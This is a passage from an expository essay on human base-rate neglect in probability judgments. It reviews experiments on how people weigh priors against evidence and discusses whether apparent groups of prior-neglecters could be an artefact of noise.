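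Howe and colleagues had two full distributions from each person, so they could estimate how much that person used the prior and how much they used the chips. They treated the prior behind the second distribution as a mixture of the person's stated prior and a flat one. With only two hypotheses, a flat prior is 50%, so the mixture is linear compression toward 50%. The mixture weight is therefore not d. Because the model assumes compression, the estimates can't show whether people compress priors or discount them by a constant factor.

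Most people ignored their own stated priors completely or almost completely. Nobody had told them anything about the bag, so their priors were guesses, and it may seem natural to drop a guess once there is evidence. The average prior was also nearly flat, with a small peak at 50%. If a person's prior was flat, the weight they gave it can't be estimated, because mixing a flat prior with another flat one changes nothing.

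In two further experiments, the researchers told people the prior, and neglect weakened. In one of these, the stated prior was the average of the priors people had assumed in the first experiment, so the improvement probably came from being told the prior, not from its shape.

Howe and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a person neglected the prior and how much they underused the chips. If some people had noisier minds than others, and noise pulled their final answers toward a default, the same people should have done more of both. If people divided a fixed amount of attention between the prior and the evidence, those who neglected one should have used the other more. The result supports neither idea as an explanation of differences between people. It is less informative about noise within a person, and most of the effect of doubt in the 30 experiments by Enke and colleagues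 was within-person.

Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated several biases at once. In each of 30 tasks, 88 people guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn chosen at random from 99 urns, which held from 1% to 99% red balls. After seeing one to three balls, they used two sliders to set their best guess and their uncertainty about it. They did this again after three, five or seven more balls.

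The model raises the whole prior distribution to a power, as Benjamin and colleagues do when there are more than two hypotheses. If someone starts with no idea about the urn, sees two red balls and then discounts the resulting belief with an exponent of 0.6, they behave as if they had seen only 1.2 red balls.

When the model allowed only for errors in using priors and evidence, the group as a whole appeared to neglect priors and overreact to evidence. Once the model included other biases, such as reading too much into a streak of one colour, the overreaction disappeared and the group as a whole showed only base-rate neglect.

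Among individuals, overreacting to streaks was the most common bias, but it didn't show up in the group average. Averages can therefore also hide errors that individuals make. Base-rate neglect did appear in the average, so it outweighed any overuse of priors in the group. This doesn't show that most people neglected priors, because a minority with severe neglect could have the same effect.

### When noise looks like a mixture

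A noise theorist can reply that the separate groups may not be real. Even if everyone has the same d, estimates of each person's d from a limited number of noisy answers will differ, so some people will seem to neglect the prior while others seem to use it fully.

How much noise spreads out the estimates of d depends on the number of answers per person. Suppose that everyone in the task used by Kong and colleagues has a d of 0.6, and that each answer strays by about 1.5 in log odds, enough to turn 50% into 18% or 82%. With about 53 usable answers per person, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.15. Nearly all of them would lie between 0.3 and 0.9, in a single hump around 0.6, with no peaks at 0 and 1. With two or three answers per person, the same noise in the answers could easily produce estimates as far apart as 0 and 1.

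Noise can also create two peaks in the answers to a single problem. If answers vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, they are about twice as concentrated near 2% and 98% as near 50%, because the percentage scale compresses large log odds near 0% and 100%. Two peaks appear whenever the standard deviation is above about 1.4. So a two-peaked distribution doesn't by itself prove that people use different rules.

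The position of the peaks is more informative. If some people are Bayesians and the others ignore the prior, one peak will be at the Bayesian answer and the other at 80% when the witness is 80% accurate. If the witness becomes 70% accurate, the second peak should move to 70%. If everyone partly discounted the prior by the same amount, with some noise, answers would not cluster at exactly the witness's accuracy, but in the cab problem they do.

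The same person might also notice the base rate on some occasions and overlook it on others, perhaps because attention wanders. If everyone noticed it half the time, one answer from each person would look the same as if half the group always noticed it and half never did. Asking each person the same question twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer, would distinguish the two cases. The table shows what to expect when the prior is 1% and the likelihood ratio is 4.

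| Pair of answers | Two stable groups | Everyone switches at random | Everyone discounts partly, with moderate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% both times | 50% of people | 25% | Few |
| 4% both times | 50% of people | 25% | Few |
| 80% once and 4% once | None | 50% | Few |
| In between both times | None | None | Most |

Stengård and colleagues found two groups, which counts against random switching as the whole explanation. If everyone switched at random, then over many problems they would all use base rates to about the same intermediate degree, and individuals would form one peak instead of two. The peak at 0.6 in Kong and colleagues' data is more ambiguous. Asking those people repeated questions would show whether they give steady intermediate answers or alternate between extremes.

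Noise may still explain more of the variation in perceptual tasks than in problems about cabs and diseases. The thesis *Information Integration in Perception and Cognition* reports that people's strategies differ much less when they combine information from their senses than when they reason about stated probabilities, so the evidence for a single noisy process may be stronger in perception.

To find out whether any individual is insensitive to extreme priors, researchers would need each person to answer many problems, some of them repeated, with priors of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and evidence of varying strength. They could then estimate each person's d at each prior, along with an exponent for the evidence. They would have to analyse people who ignore the prior at all three levels separately, because those people's answers can't show whether d falls. Among the rest, each person's d should fall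 as the prior gets smaller if compression is right, but only the average should fall if the group is a mixture of constant discounters.
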